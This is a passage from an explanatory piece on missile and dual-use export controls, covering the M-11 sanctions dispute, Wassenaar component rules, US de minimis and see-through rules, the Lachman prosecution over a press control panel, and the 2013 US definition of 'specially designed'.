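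Indian space scientists claimed that their colleagues had obtained drawings of the engine from Russian experts despite American objections. If so, the drawings were evidently not enough, and ISRO still lacked much of what the contract would have provided, such as training and help from engineers who had already made the engine work.

The loss of the contract explains only part of the delay. Hydrogen engines are difficult for everyone to build, and India's stock of ready-made Russian engines made developing its own less urgent. But ISRO had expected to be building engines soon after 1995, so withholding the means of production probably delayed it by more than a decade.

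The delay mainly affected India's satellite launches. In 1999 India tested the Agni-II, an all-solid-fuel missile with a range of about 2,000 kilometres, which needed no cryogenic engine. The American policy held back India's cryogenic engine technology, but it did little to stop the missiles that the regime was set up to prevent.

### The first M-11 sanctions

The M-11 is a Chinese mobile, solid-fuel ballistic missile. In April 1991 the Wall Street Journal reported that China was selling Pakistan a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 290 kilometres, just short of the regime's 300-kilometre threshold. American officials still counted the M-11 as a Category I missile because they judged it inherently capable of meeting the range and payload threshold.

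American intelligence had seen M-11 launch vehicles in Pakistan, but not the missiles. In June 1991 the first Bush administration sanctioned two Chinese companies for transferring M-11 technology. The sanctions blocked exports of satellites, high-speed computers and missile equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The administration waived them in March 1992, after China promised in writing to observe the regime's guidelines. Before the waiver took effect, the press reported that China had delivered M-11 guidance units to Pakistan.

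### "Complete missiles or components?"

In December 1992, newspapers reported that American analysts had spotted perhaps two dozen M-11s in Pakistan. Some officials suggested that China might have modified the missiles to stay within the regime's limits. The Clinton administration inherited the question and reached a decision on 24 August 1993.

Lynn Davis, the under secretary of state responsible, found "unambiguous evidence" of a Category II transfer, but the evidence of a Category I transfer was ambiguous. The administration therefore imposed the lighter penalty on Pakistan's defense ministry and on a group of Chinese ministries and companies. Davis told reporters that conclusive evidence of an M-11 in Pakistan would have led to the heavier penalty, as Scherr and Dybvik reported in *China, Pakistan Hit by US Sanctions for Missile Deal* (1993).

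Michael McCurry, the State Department's spokesman, estimated that the lighter penalty would affect $400 million to $500 million of trade a year, mainly in satellites and satellite technology. It applied only to American exports. McCurry said Category I sanctions would also have affected Chinese exports to the United States.

The rule on subsystems should have made it less important to find a complete missile. At the same briefing, McCurry listed rocket stages, engines and guidance sets as Category I items. If the guidance units reported in 1992 existed and met the regime's accuracy threshold, they were enough on their own to require the heavier penalty. Yet Davis publicly tied a Category I finding to proof of a complete M-11.

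American satellite makers lobbied hard against the sanctions, and within days the administration offered to negotiate. In October 1994 China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of meeting the Category I threshold, and the United States waived the sanctions from 1 November. The phrase "inherently capable" settled the argument about modified missiles, because advertising a lower range would no longer exempt the M-11. But the Congressional Research Service noted in 1996 that the pledge did not mention missile technology, for which the United States had sanctioned China in both 1991 and 1993.

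### Crates at Sargodha

By 1995 most of the American intelligence community reportedly believed that more than 30 M-11s were in crates at Pakistan's Sargodha air base. The evidence included intercepted messages, human sources and satellite photographs of the crates, though no photograph showed a missile outside a crate. Another press report described a 1988 contract for missiles, launchers and support equipment, on which Pakistan had paid $83 million in late 1992. Chinese experts were due to visit to unpack and assemble the missiles.

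*China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2003) describes how the evidence became more public over the next few years. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told a Senate committee in June 1998 that China had delivered 34 M-11s in November 1992. In September 1999 the intelligence community first said publicly that Pakistan had M-11s from China. Five days later the State Department replied that it required a "high standard of evidence" and had not yet decided that Category I sanctions were warranted.

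Officials had defensible reasons for caution. The law applies only to firms that act knowingly, and a photograph of a crate does not show what is inside. The penalties would also have seriously damaged trade and diplomacy.

Critics in Congress thought the caution was a pretext and accused the administration of delaying decisions, rewriting reports and setting the standard of proof too high. In September 2000 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee blamed "bureaucratic maneuvers", including a failure to schedule the meetings at which agencies would have considered the findings. President Clinton had come close to conceding the point in 1998, when he complained that sanctions laws put pressure on officials to "fudge an evaluation of the facts". Senator Jesse Helms quoted the complaint at a hearing recorded in *Senate Hearing 105-841*.

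The administration's position was reasonable in 1993, when it was also willing to give up several hundred million dollars of trade, but much harder to defend in late 1999, after the intelligence agencies had endorsed the finding. The stakes were also higher by then, because Congress had moved satellites back to the Munitions List in March 1999, so a Category I penalty would have stopped American companies from sending satellites to the sanctioned Chinese firms for launch.

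The distinction between missiles and components gave both governments a reason to prefer calling the shipment components. China, which denied transferring any M-11s, faced a lighter penalty if the crates held only components. The US administration could punish a transfer of components without causing a much larger break with Beijing.

The United States could apply the top grade of sanctions in the Indian case, over an engine for satellite launches, because ISRO and Glavkosmos had signed openly and did not hide what they were trading. China's secret shipment to Pakistan, which most analysts believed to be nuclear-capable missiles, drew the lower grade.

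### The waiver of November 2000

On 21 November 2000, the administration announced that it had found that Chinese entities had transferred Category I and Category II items to Pakistan and Category II items to Iran, and that it was waiving the sanctions on China. In return, China promised not to help any country develop Category I ballistic missiles and to publish a list of controlled missile items. The United States resumed processing licenses for satellite launches on Chinese rockets. Scoblic reported in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (2000) that the accompanying sanctions on Pakistani and Iranian bodies would have little economic effect, because other American sanctions already covered them.

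Even then the public finding was vague. In the U.S. State Department's *State Department Daily Briefing* (2000), Boucher, by then the department's chief spokesman, defined Category I items as "complete missiles, their major subsystems, or their production facilities". That definition would cover a guidance set or a factory as well as an M-11. The Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* nevertheless treats the decision, which came eight years after the delivery, as a finding that China had transferred complete missiles.

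Pakistan, meanwhile, was acquiring the kind of production technology that India had been refused. The Washington Post reported in 1996 that American intelligence believed China had supplied blueprints and equipment for a missile plant near Rawalpindi. Analysts disagreed about whether the plant would make complete M-11s or only some major components, so the question of whole missiles or parts came up again.

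Chinese supplies continued after the 2000 pledge. The Washington Times reported that a Chinese company had sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components in the first months of 2001. In September 2001, the United States imposed Category II sanctions on a Chinese metallurgical firm. China published its control list in August 2002. Kan records that by January 2003 the Director of Central Intelligence was reporting that Chinese entities had helped Pakistan move towards serial production of its own solid-fuel missiles.

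## The Wassenaar lists: controlled parts inside uncontrolled goods

In the M-11 dispute, officials argued about how much of a missile China had shipped. Officials who license dual-use goods more often deal with a listed part inside a harmless product, such as a precise angle sensor in a telescope. Requiring a license for every such product would delay a great deal of ordinary trade, but exempting them all would let a buyer get the sensor without a license by removing it from a telescope.

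The Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list has nine categories, from special materials to aerospace. The EU merges the list's entries with those of the other regimes in a single annex. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) set out the edition of this annex that applied until 20 November 2026. Entry 2B001 covers machine tools. The 2 stands for materials processing, the B stands for test and production equipment, and a final number below 100 means that the item comes from Wassenaar.

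### How entries cover parts

Some parts have entries of their own, with technical limits that a maker can check on a test bench. A linear position feedback unit, for example, is a scale that tells a machine tool's controller where the cutting head is. The list covers a unit specially designed for machine tools if its error is smaller than

800 + (600 × *L* ÷ 1,000) nanometres,

where *L* is the effective length of the scale in millimetres. A scale one metre long is therefore on the list if its error is below 1,400 nanometres, or 1.4 thousandths of a millimetre.

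An entry like this applies no matter who buys the part, but its numerical limits go out of date. In December 2012, Wassenaar members agreed to raise the limit for one type of programmable chip from more than 200 input and output connections to 500 or more, because chips had improved (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2013). They also agreed to drop a limit based on the number of logic gates, which the bureau called arbitrary.

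Other entries cover a machine and its "specially designed components". The entry for ramjets and scramjets, engines that use their own forward speed to compress air, covers every such component and sets no technical limit. Wassenaar members have not agreed on a definition of "specially designed", so a part may need a license in one member state but not in another.

One entry covers specially designed jet-engine parts that use certain listed turbine technologies, if they are for a listed engine, an engine from outside the EU and the Wassenaar membership, or an engine whose origin the maker does not know. A maker therefore cannot avoid the control by not asking where the engine comes from.

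In a few entries, one part is enough to put the whole product on the list. A liquid-fuel rocket propulsion system needs a license if it contains any of several listed parts, such as a turbopump that works at more than 17.5 megapascals. Similarly, exporters must check encryption against its own section of the list even when it is only one component of another product.

Drafters cannot foresee every product that might contain a listed part, so the EU annex relies on a general note near the beginning to cover the ones they did not foresee.

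### The principal element note

The note is meant to stop exporters from defeating the controls by shipping listed components inside unlisted goods. It applies when the components are the "principal element" of the goods and a buyer can feasibly remove them or use them for other purposes. It also covers whole industrial plants, which can contain a lot of listed equipment.

Both conditions must hold for the product to be controlled. An exporter may therefore ship a product with a listed part that is easy to remove, provided the part is minor. A product that consists mostly of a listed part is also exempt, but only if nobody could remove the part or put it to another use. This second exemption is narrow, because even a sensor sealed permanently into its housing counts as usable for other purposes if the buyer could use the two together for something else. The missile regime's rule on Category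 I items is stricter, because it applies however minor the item is and even if the buyer could copy the item but not remove it.

Officials weigh "quantity, value and technological know-how" and "other special circumstances" to decide whether the components are the principal element. The European Commission gives no percentages and does not rank the factors. Value is the easiest to establish because it is on the invoice. Know-how may matter more, because a part worth a twentieth of the price may be the only one the buyer cannot make. The note also refers to "the goods being procured", which suggests that officials should look at the actual order as well as the product's design.

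### One telescope mount, two orders

A hypothetical EU firm makes motorised mounts that turn observatory telescopes to follow the stars. Each mount contains two rotary encoders, sensors that measure the angle of a shaft. The encoders' maker designed them for machine tools, and their error is less than 0.9 second of arc, roughly the angle that a two-centimetre coin covers at 4.6 kilometres. That accuracy puts the encoders on the list, but the mount has no entry.

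A university orders one complete mount for $60,000. The encoders account for $12,000, or 20 percent of the price. Most of the rest is for bearings, motors and tracking software, which also took most of the skill to develop. The encoders can feasibly be removed, since a technician could unscrew them in an afternoon, but they are not the principal element, so the firm can ship the mount without a license.

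A trading company then orders 60 mounts without motors or software, at $18,000 each. The encoders now make up two-thirds of the price and most of the technology, and the order contains 120 of them. The buyer has never dealt in telescopes and wants plugs that fit a milling machine's controller. Every factor favors treating the encoders as the principal element of the goods, so the firm needs a license.

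Many real orders would be harder to judge. If a complete mount cost $25,000, the encoders would be 48 percent of the price, and officials in two member states could reasonably disagree. The exporter has to decide before shipping, usually knowing less about the buyer than a government does.

### Kits that turn aircraft into drones

The principal element note cannot make a conversion kit controlled if none of the kit's parts has an entry. Wassenaar members therefore gave such kits their own entry, 9A012.b.3 in the EU's numbering. It covers equipment or components specially designed to convert a manned aircraft or airship into a listed drone.

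A drone is on the list if its maker designed it to fly under control beyond the operator's sight and it can fly for an hour. Half an hour is enough if the drone is also designed to take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 kilometres per hour. Almost any light aeroplane can fly for an hour, so these limits exclude few aeroplanes converted into drones. The limits are much lower than the missile regime's threshold.

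A kit might contain motors to move the pedals and control column, a flight computer and a radio link. The exporter needs a license for it even if the buyer already owns the aircraft. Sending the kit in several parcels doesn't remove this requirement if the maker designed each part for the conversion, because the entry covers individual components too.

A buyer could still assemble a kit from ordinary parts, such as an industrial motor, a hobbyist's autopilot and a commercial radio. None of these is specially designed to convert an aircraft, and no seller would need to know about the other parts. The buyer would then have to make the parts work together. Software for that might need a license even if the hardware did not, because a separate entry covers software specially designed or modified to operate listed drones.

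### Why the machine-tool entry lost its components

Before the changes of December 2012, the heading of the machine-tool entry also mentioned "specially designed components". The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that it removed the phrase from the American version of the heading to match a change in a later line on deep-hole drilling machines, which can bore holes more than five metres deep. The phrase had apparently covered components only for those machines, so removing it changed less than the heading suggests.

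The bureau's reason was that the components of these machines are general and not specially designed. If so, the phrase covered almost nothing, yet every supplier of a motor or a coolant pump for a drilling machine had to work out whether it applied. Removing it saved them that work with little loss of security. The argument is weaker for a part such as a long bed casting, which may fit only one model of machine, though a buyer who can make everything else can probably get a casting made too.

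The list still includes several of the parts that make a machine tool precise, such as position feedback units, rotary tables, tilting spindles and controller software. The last three are also on Canada's list. Of the three crates that held the milling machine, the one with the bed and frame would need no license, but the one with the table and spindle would if either part was on the list. The controller might need one because of its software.

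The members replaced a catch-all phrase with a short list of parts that are hard to make, but kept the catch-all for other equipment, including hot isostatic presses and ramjets. Such a list suits a mature industry, in which officials know which parts are hard to make.

### Counting American content

Under the US Commerce Department's de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is exempt from the department's export regulations if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value. That limit applies to most destinations, but it drops to 10 percent for a few embargoed countries, such as Cuba.

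Some goods have no allowance. A foreign product that contains any of the military parts the United States moved to the Commerce list in the 2010s needs a Commerce license to go to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, however little the parts are worth. A 2026 rule on chips also has no allowance.

Exporters count only the American content that would need a license if they sent it to the same destination on its own. The share is

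value of controlled American content ÷ value of the finished product × 100.

Suppose that the encoders in the telescope mount are American, and that they would need a license for Vietnam and for Cuba. In the complete mount, the share is

12,000 ÷ 60,000 × 100 = 20 percent.

The European firm can send this mount to Vietnam without an American license, but needs one for Cuba. For the stripped-down mount, the share is 67 percent, so the firm needs an American license for either country.

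A firm that knows its prices and the classification of its parts can do this calculation without guessing what an official will think. But price is a poor measure of military value. If the firm added enough expensive bearings and software to justify a price of $120,000, the encoders would make up exactly 10 percent of the price, and the rule would no longer stop the sale to Cuba. The firm could not get the same result by just changing the invoice, because it must use fair market values.

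Under the principal element note, an official could disregard the extra equipment and ask why the customer wanted the goods. This flexibility creates uncertainty for honest exporters.

### Munitions parts inside civilian products

The State Department's rules for weapons have no general allowance for small amounts of American content. A part on the Munitions List stays under those rules after a foreign manufacturer builds it into something else, and anyone who wants to re-export the finished product needs the department's approval. Lawyers call this the see-through rule. If the European firm's $60,000 telescope mount contained a single $50 part from the Munitions List, the firm would need the department's approval to re-export it.

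The same principle applies to products made in the United States. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million to settle charges that it had exported airliners containing a small gyroscope, the QRS-11, without State Department licenses. The gyroscope was on the Munitions List because missiles could use it too. It accounted for a tiny fraction of each aircraft's value.

Exporters complain that the rule drives foreign manufacturers to design American parts out of their products. A manufacturer that uses even one such part has to ask Washington about every later sale to a new country, so it may prefer a slightly worse European part. After Congress moved satellites to the Munitions List in 1999, the European firm Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites free of American munitions parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. American suppliers lost those orders, and if the satellites were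 as advertised, Washington could no longer control where they went.

Defenders of the rule reply that a percentage threshold would be useless for parts like the QRS-11. A missile gyroscope is a negligible share of an airliner's price, so a buyer could acquire one legally by buying an aircraft, or more cheaply by buying its standby instruments. They add that the reforms of the 2010s resolved much of the complaint, because the de minimis rule now applies to parts that moved to the Commerce list, for most destinations.

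The complaint is strongest for parts that European or Asian firms also make, because American suppliers lose sales and the rule doesn't keep the technology from anyone. A part that only American firms can make is hard to design out, and the rule gives Washington real control. The Munitions List contains both kinds, so the overall strength of the complaint depends heavily on how often officials remove parts that have become widely available.

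Britain has made some low-content defence exports easier. Mr. Sanctions' *ECJU updates OGL, adds OGEL for defence exports* (2026) reports that the country's Export Control Joint Unit introduced a general license for "De-Minimis" exports under an Agreement on Defence Export Controls. The unit said the license was meant to simplify licensing for joint defence work with close partners.

### The Wassenaar lists in late 2026

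Any member can block a change to the common lists, and both Russia and Ukraine are members, but the Wassenaar states still make routine updates. At their December 2025 meeting they revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement. They also dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant.

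New controls are harder to agree on. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions, and that a growing number of states and the EU responded with their own controls. WorldECR (2024) reported that the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one" coalition without Russia. Russia was still a member a year later. Some of the frustration came more from the Arrangement's slow procedures than from Russia, since members hold only one plenary meeting a year.

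Governments added their own controls long before the recent vetoes. When Wassenaar members removed certain software and technology for aircraft flight controls from their control list in 2012, the United States kept national controls on them. But the EU's common list first included items without the regimes' agreement in November 2025, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, an alert from the law firm Hogan Lovells. These items have numbers in the 500s, and the European Commission based their listing on commitments that all EU member states had accepted outside the consensus process.

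The EU's entry 2B510 covers certain 3D printers for metal parts "and specially designed components therefor". The EU adopted this catch-all for parts of a newer metal-shaping technology after Wassenaar members had dropped the same phrase for machine tools. Officials may be less sure which parts will prove hard to make for a metal printer than for a machine tool, which would be a good reason to cover them all.

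The edition that took effect on 20 November 2026 extended the 500 series, partly to components. The new items AEB lists include more integrated circuits, semiconductor power switches and inductive rotary encoders, and more chipmaking equipment. In July 2026 the Commission also published a compilation of member states' national lists, and any member state may require a license for an item on another's list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains.

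These additions avoid a veto, but they do not bind other Wassenaar members. A buyer who cannot get a license for a German encoder may be able to buy a similar one from a member that has not adopted the control. Members must report sales that undercut another member's refusal, but this duty presumably does not cover items outside the common lists. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

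## United States v. Lachman: a control panel built for a larger machine

An American prosecution that ran from 1993 to 2008 depended on the meaning of "specially designed" in the Commerce Department's entry for hot isostatic presses. An American company had sold an Indian defense laboratory a control panel for such a press. The panel could run both a small press, which needed no license, and a large one, which did.

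Besides compacting powders, these presses can densify carbon/carbon, a material that can withstand intense heat and pressure. Once densified, it is suitable for rocket parts, including those of nuclear-capable ballistic missiles. In 1988 the department's list therefore covered presses with a chamber at least 5 inches (127 millimetres) across, along with "specially designed" components, accessories and controls for them. Exporters needed a license to send any of these anywhere except Canada. The list used "specially designed" more than 100 times without a general definition.

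### From 18 inches to 4.9

Fiber Materials, a Maine company, specialised in carbon/carbon and did over two-thirds of its work for the American military. In 1985 it contracted to supply India's Defense Research and Development Laboratory with a control panel and a press with an 18-inch chamber. The First Circuit stated the facts in the light most favorable to the prosecution in the main appeal ruling, *United States v. Lachman* (2004), because it was reviewing an acquittal that had overturned a jury's verdict. The defendants disputed several points.

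Fiber Materials made the deal through its British subsidiary. Britain also required a license for presses of 5 inches or more, and the company could not get one, according to the First Circuit's *United States v. Lachman* (2008). In January 1987 the company and the laboratory changed the order to a press with a 4.9-inch chamber, to be exported from the United States. The original chamber's cross-section would have been about 13 times as large. On the same day, the company's president, Maurice Subilia, signed a letter promising the laboratory that the control panel would have "added capacity" for future expansion to a "larger vessel size".

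Subilia told the engineers to base the panel on one that ran 20-inch presses. The small press had two heating zones, but the panel had controllers for five. Five zones would have ruined the structure of the small press, according to evidence described in *United States v. Lachman* (D. Mass. 2003). The panel had a switch that turned off the three extra controllers so that it could run the small press safely.

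In March 1988 the company agreed to provide the laboratory with a large press as well. It arranged for firms in Switzerland and England to make the components and ship them directly to India. The next month it exported the small press and the panel from the United States without applying for a license. In April 1991 its engineers connected the panel to the large press. The company then warned the laboratory that running both presses from one panel would be impractical, and contracted to supply a two-zone panel for the small press.

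The small press was below the size limit, and prosecutors did not claim that the foreign-made press needed an American license, so the case depended on the panel.

### The trial

In July 1993 a grand jury indicted Subilia, Fiber Materials, one of its subsidiaries, and Walter Lachman, the company's chairman and principal owner. Prosecutors wanted to show the trial jury the laboratory's original request for bids, which mentioned missile development, and newspaper articles about India's Agni missile. The trial judge, Douglas Woodlock, excluded both from the prosecution's main case, and the First Circuit upheld that decision in *United States v. Lachman* (1995). Whether the listing covered the panel depended on the panel's relationship to a large press, regardless of what the laboratory planned to make with it, and evidence about nuclear missiles might have led jurors to convict for the wrong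 reason. The court added that exporting an unlisted item does not violate this law "no matter how vehemently the government objects".

At the trial in March 1995, the defendants argued that the entry covered individual controls, not whole panels, and that they had designed this panel only for the 4.9-inch press. They also asked Woodlock to tell the jurors that a panel is specially designed for a large press only if it has no other function or use.

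Woodlock refused. Under the jury instructions, jurors could find the panel specially designed even if it had other uses, as long as the company had designed it partly to control a listed press and it could do so when it left the United States. To convict, they also had to find that the defendants knew the panel needed a license. They convicted all four defendants.

### The COCOM minutes of 1975

After the trial, the defense found evidence that American officials had themselves used the narrower meaning. The most important evidence was the minutes of a COCOM meeting on 9 April 1975, which the defense obtained through a trial in Germany. COCOM mattered because the Commerce Department had copied its entry on presses from COCOM's list. In a discussion of machines "specially designed" for making turbine blades and jet engines, the American delegation explained that the phrase meant "an equipment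 used solely for a particular purpose".

The delegation was addressing a fairly narrow problem. A factory might add special fixtures to a standard machine, and the Americans wanted to control the specialised machines but not the standard ones. The Americans took a different position in 1978, when COCOM discussed presses that stretch metal into shape for aircraft. They said such a press could be specially designed for aircraft work if it had capabilities for that work that other presses lacked, even if another industry could also use it.

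The defense also collected statements from former officials. Richard Sheil, a Commerce licensing officer at the time of the export, said he had taught the exclusive-use definition at public seminars. Two people remembered hearing it from him at a conference in San Diego in March 1988, a month before the panel shipped. Mario Dorigo, a former Dutch negotiator at COCOM, said that a control unit able to run both listed and unlisted equipment was generally understood to fall outside the phrase, even if its maker intended it for listed equipment.

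Prosecutors eventually conceded that some licensing officers had used the exclusive-use meaning. They argued that Commerce had applied it to electronics, for which people were quickly finding harmless uses, and a broader meaning to industrial machinery. But the machines COCOM discussed in 1975 were industrial machinery.

### Acquittal and reversal

Woodlock set the verdict aside in July 2003. Lachman and Subilia had faced 41 to 51 months in prison under the sentencing guidelines. Woodlock called their conduct "reprehensible" and had no doubt that they had exploited imprecise rules for profit. But he found that "specially designed" had several reasonable meanings, and he saw no evidence that Commerce had ever settled on one for this entry. He held that the entry was too vague to support a criminal conviction, because exporters could not tell what the law prohibited and he had in effect supplied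 the missing rule after the event, in his own jury instruction.

The First Circuit reversed that ruling in October 2004. The judges found support in dictionaries for both readings, so they asked which better served the statute's aim of protecting national security without unduly restricting trade. They thought an exclusive-use rule would allow "easy evasion", because a designer could give any sensitive part a harmless second use. They held that a device is specially designed for a listed item if its maker intentionally created it for use with that item and it can be used that way in fact, not just "in theory".

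The judges disregarded the COCOM minutes because exporters could not have read them and because, in their view, officials' private understandings do not determine what a public rule means. They also rejected the missile regime's exclusive-use wording, which Commerce had adopted only in 1991 and had expressly limited to that regime. On vagueness, they reasoned that companies in this business consult lawyers and can ask Commerce for an opinion. They gave the seminar remarks no weight, partly because anyone planning to break the law could plant a question and later use the answer as a defense.

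The argument about evasion is strong, but the one about fair warning is weaker. The judges expected exporters to work out the meaning from the statute's purposes, even though Commerce's own officials had reached different answers. An exporter could have asked for an opinion, but it would not have bound the department. These defendants had less reason to complain, because the jury had found that they knew they needed a license.

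Woodlock then denied a new trial and sentenced both men to three years of probation. Lachman had to spend the first year in home detention, while Subilia had six months of community confinement followed by a year at home. Woodlock also fined the two men and Fiber Materials $250,000 each.

The First Circuit upheld the convictions of Lachman and the companies in March 2008, almost twenty years after the export. Subilia had dropped his appeal. The defense argued that the COCOM minutes and similar evidence would have helped show an honest belief in the exclusive-use reading. The judges replied that neither man had claimed such a belief at trial, even though the defense already had a former Commerce official willing to support that reading.

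In March 2007 Commerce had also barred Lachman and both companies from exporting until November 2015 (Federal Register, 2007). It lifted the ban on Fiber Materials about a year early, after the company changed owners and its compliance program was reviewed (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Order Waiving Remainder of Denial Order Period*).

### Testing the two readings

Woodlock thought the prosecution would have failed under the exclusive-use reading, because the switch let the panel safely run the small press too. Without the switch, the panel would probably have been useful only with a large press, and so would have needed a license under either reading. The exclusive-use reading would therefore have let the company avoid the license requirement by adding a switch.

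A seller could get around other size limits the same way, by shipping a machine just below the limit with controls, pumps and a power supply big enough for a larger one. The buyer would then get the larger chamber from another country. Surendra Dhir, a Commerce official who testified for the prosecution, said that an exporter could avoid the license requirement for such a panel only by permanently disabling its excess capacity. The missile regime's measure of a drone's range likewise ignores operating restrictions.

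The wider reading could cover too much. Clif Burns, an export lawyer, argued in Export Law Blog's *"Specially Designed" May Not Mean What You Think It Means* (2007) that exporters would have to check whether each component of an unlisted product could also work in a listed one. For example, a small press's power supply might also work in a large press. Requiring intent reduces this problem, but Burns doubted that anyone could reliably distinguish parts meant to work with a listed item from parts that just happen to.

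The table applies three possible tests to parts exported with a 4.9-inch press. Under the test in the last column, a part needs a license merely because it could work with a large press. Neither court accepted that test.

| Part | Exclusive use | Intended use (the 2004 ruling) | Mere capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-zone panel that cannot run the small press | License | License | License |
| The Lachman panel, with its switch | No license | License | License |
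| Standard five-zone panel that a maker sells with all its presses | No license | Probably a license | License |
| General-purpose power supply that happens to suit a large press | No license | No license | License |
| Two-zone panel that cannot run a large press | No license | No license | No license |

The standard panel is the hardest case. Suppose a manufacturer uses one five-zone panel for its whole range of presses because one design costs less than two, and sells a small press to a university that will never want a larger one. The 2004 ruling seems to require a license, because the manufacturer designed the panel partly for large presses and the panel can run them. The test depends on what the designer intended, so the university's plans make no difference. The judges did not have to consider this problem, because Fiber Materials had built its panel for a customer that wanted a large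 press.

Some former officials favored a test between the two readings. Daniel Cook, who worked at Commerce and its predecessor agencies from 1966 to 1994, would have asked whether the part had some capability that only the listed machine needed. The three extra controllers would meet that test whatever the company had intended. This may be why some defense witnesses later told prosecutors that the panel needed a license even under an exclusive-use reading. But the university's panel would also need a license under Cook's test.

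### What the evidence of intent added

An engineer examining the panel could have counted five controllers and found the switch, but could not have told why the extra capacity was there. The company might have copied an old design to save money, or hoped to sell the same panel to other customers. Subilia's letter and his instructions to the engineers linked the extra controllers to a larger press. Before the panel left the United States, the contract of March 1988 showed that the laboratory was due to get such a press. The later order for a two-zone panel fits this account, but it also fits Lachman's claim that the plan changed as the customer made new decisions.

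Prosecutors also had to prove that the defendants knew they were breaking the law, and they could not prove that from the hardware either. The First Circuit remarked in 1995 that the choice of 4.9 inches "pretty much shows" that someone at the company knew about the entry. Prosecutors had evidence that Lachman discussed the project with Subilia every day and was familiar with the rule on panels. He also talked of getting around Commerce officials by having parts made abroad and assembled in India, but he said this after the export. No witness had heard him discuss the panel's exact features, so the case against him was circumstantial. The First Circuit thought the evidence was enough, and added that the jury could consider his failure to ask Commerce for a ruling.

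Prosecutors will rarely find a letter as useful as Subilia's. A more careful seller could make the same promise by telephone, and a company that resells another firm's part may have no record of what the designer intended. While drafting the definition that the United States adopted in 2013, Commerce said it wanted a test that would not require anyone to "divine the intentions of the original designer", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012). The department also said its draft was not inconsistent with the missile regime's definition.

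ION Geophysical, a maker of seismic equipment, objected in *ION Comments on "Specially Designed" Definition* that no definition could be consistent with both the Lachman ruling and the missile regime. The objection is sound if both are taken literally, because the Lachman panel needed a license under the court's test but would not have been specially designed under the regime's.

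## The United States definition of "specially designed" since 2013

After the Lachman ruling of 2004, exporters had to consult a court opinion about the control panel of a press to learn what "specially designed" meant. Since 15 October 2013, the Commerce regulations have contained a general definition that exporters can apply by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. It applies to every entry on Commerce's list that uses the phrase as a condition of control. The State Department adopted nearly the same definition for the Munitions List.

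### Military parts on Commerce's list

The Obama administration needed a definition because it was about to move many military parts to Commerce's list. The Munitions List had mostly controlled those parts through catch-all entries. One entry, quoted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2012 proposal, covered all components, parts and accessories "specifically designed or modified" for military aircraft, with a few exceptions such as tires. No official had a list of the individual parts. The Bureau's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013) called it "physically impossible and impractical" to write one, because the list would have to name every part that anyone had ever specially designed for any military item, American or foreign.

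The bureau therefore kept the catch-all method. It created the 600 series, a group of entries for former munitions, starting with military aircraft and gas turbine engines. The early paragraphs of each entry list particular items. A paragraph marked .x (9A610.x for military aircraft) then controls all other parts, components, accessories and attachments specially designed for that kind of equipment. A paragraph marked .y lists parts that need only the lightest controls, even if their makers specially designed them for military use. The bureau draws up the .y list separately for each kind of equipment. For example, hoses might belong on the list for military vehicles, but some aircraft hoses are too important to go on the list for aircraft.

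The scope of every .x paragraph depends on what "specially designed" means, and companies had been using several meanings. Some applied the missile regime's exclusive-use wording to all their products, and others only to missile items. Many treated any part as specially designed if they had altered it even slightly for a controlled product. Competitors could therefore sell similar parts under different rules. These differences suggest that the phrase had no natural meaning that everyone understood, although some companies told the bureau it did. Dombek and Jensen cited the Lachman ruling as evidence of how subjective the old wording was.

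In June 2012 the Bureau of Industry and Security also asked whether it could name the controlled components instead of relying on the term "specially designed". It received only four replies, two of which stressed the difficulties. For entries that came from the supplier regimes, the bureau would have had to make the changes in cooperation with the regimes' other members. It kept the idea as a long-term project.

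### What paragraph (a) covers

The definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, has two steps. Paragraph (a) is deliberately broad, and paragraph (b) then excludes parts that do not warrant control. Officials call this "catch and release".

Paragraph (a)(1) covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions in the list entry. Development here means every stage before serial production, including design research and prototypes. The bureau's example comes from an entry for devices that set off explosives electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that could set off a charge if someone connected the two, but it is not specially designed for that purpose because it has a short range and simple coding. A transmitter with a longer range, coding that resists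 interference and signals specific to blasting caps would be specially designed.

For a finished product or a material, paragraph (a)(1) is the whole test, and none of the exclusions apply.

Paragraph (a)(2) is much broader and covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" an item described on either control list. Under the regulations, a part is a single piece that people do not normally take apart, and a component is an assembly of parts. An accessory or attachment is an optional addition, such as the bag that collects grass on a riding lawnmower.

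The 2012 draft would have covered a part only if the listed item needed it to function as designed. Companies asked whether that included the airbags or anti-lock brakes of a military vehicle. The bureau dropped the condition because it wanted a test that would lead ten people with the same facts to the same answer. It accepted that the new wording would cover more parts, including insignificant ones, and relied on the exclusions to remove many of them.

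### The six exclusions

A part that meets any one of the exclusions in paragraph (b) is not specially designed. In the table, an "ordinary product" is one that is unlisted or that Commerce lists only for anti-terrorism reasons. An anti-terrorism listing is the lightest grade of control and requires no license for most destinations.

| Paragraph | What it excludes | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
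| (b)(1) | A part that officials have classified as unlisted or under an entry without the phrase "specially designed" | A State Department ruling, or a Commerce classification cleared with State and Defense |
| (b)(2) | Fasteners, washers, spacers, insulators, grommets, bushings, springs, wire and solder | Proof that the part is one of these |
| (b)(3) | A part equivalent to one used in an ordinary product that is or was in production | A comparison of the two parts |
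| (b)(4) | A part developed for both listed and ordinary products | Records from its development |
| (b)(5) | A general-purpose part, developed for no particular product or type of product | Records from its development |
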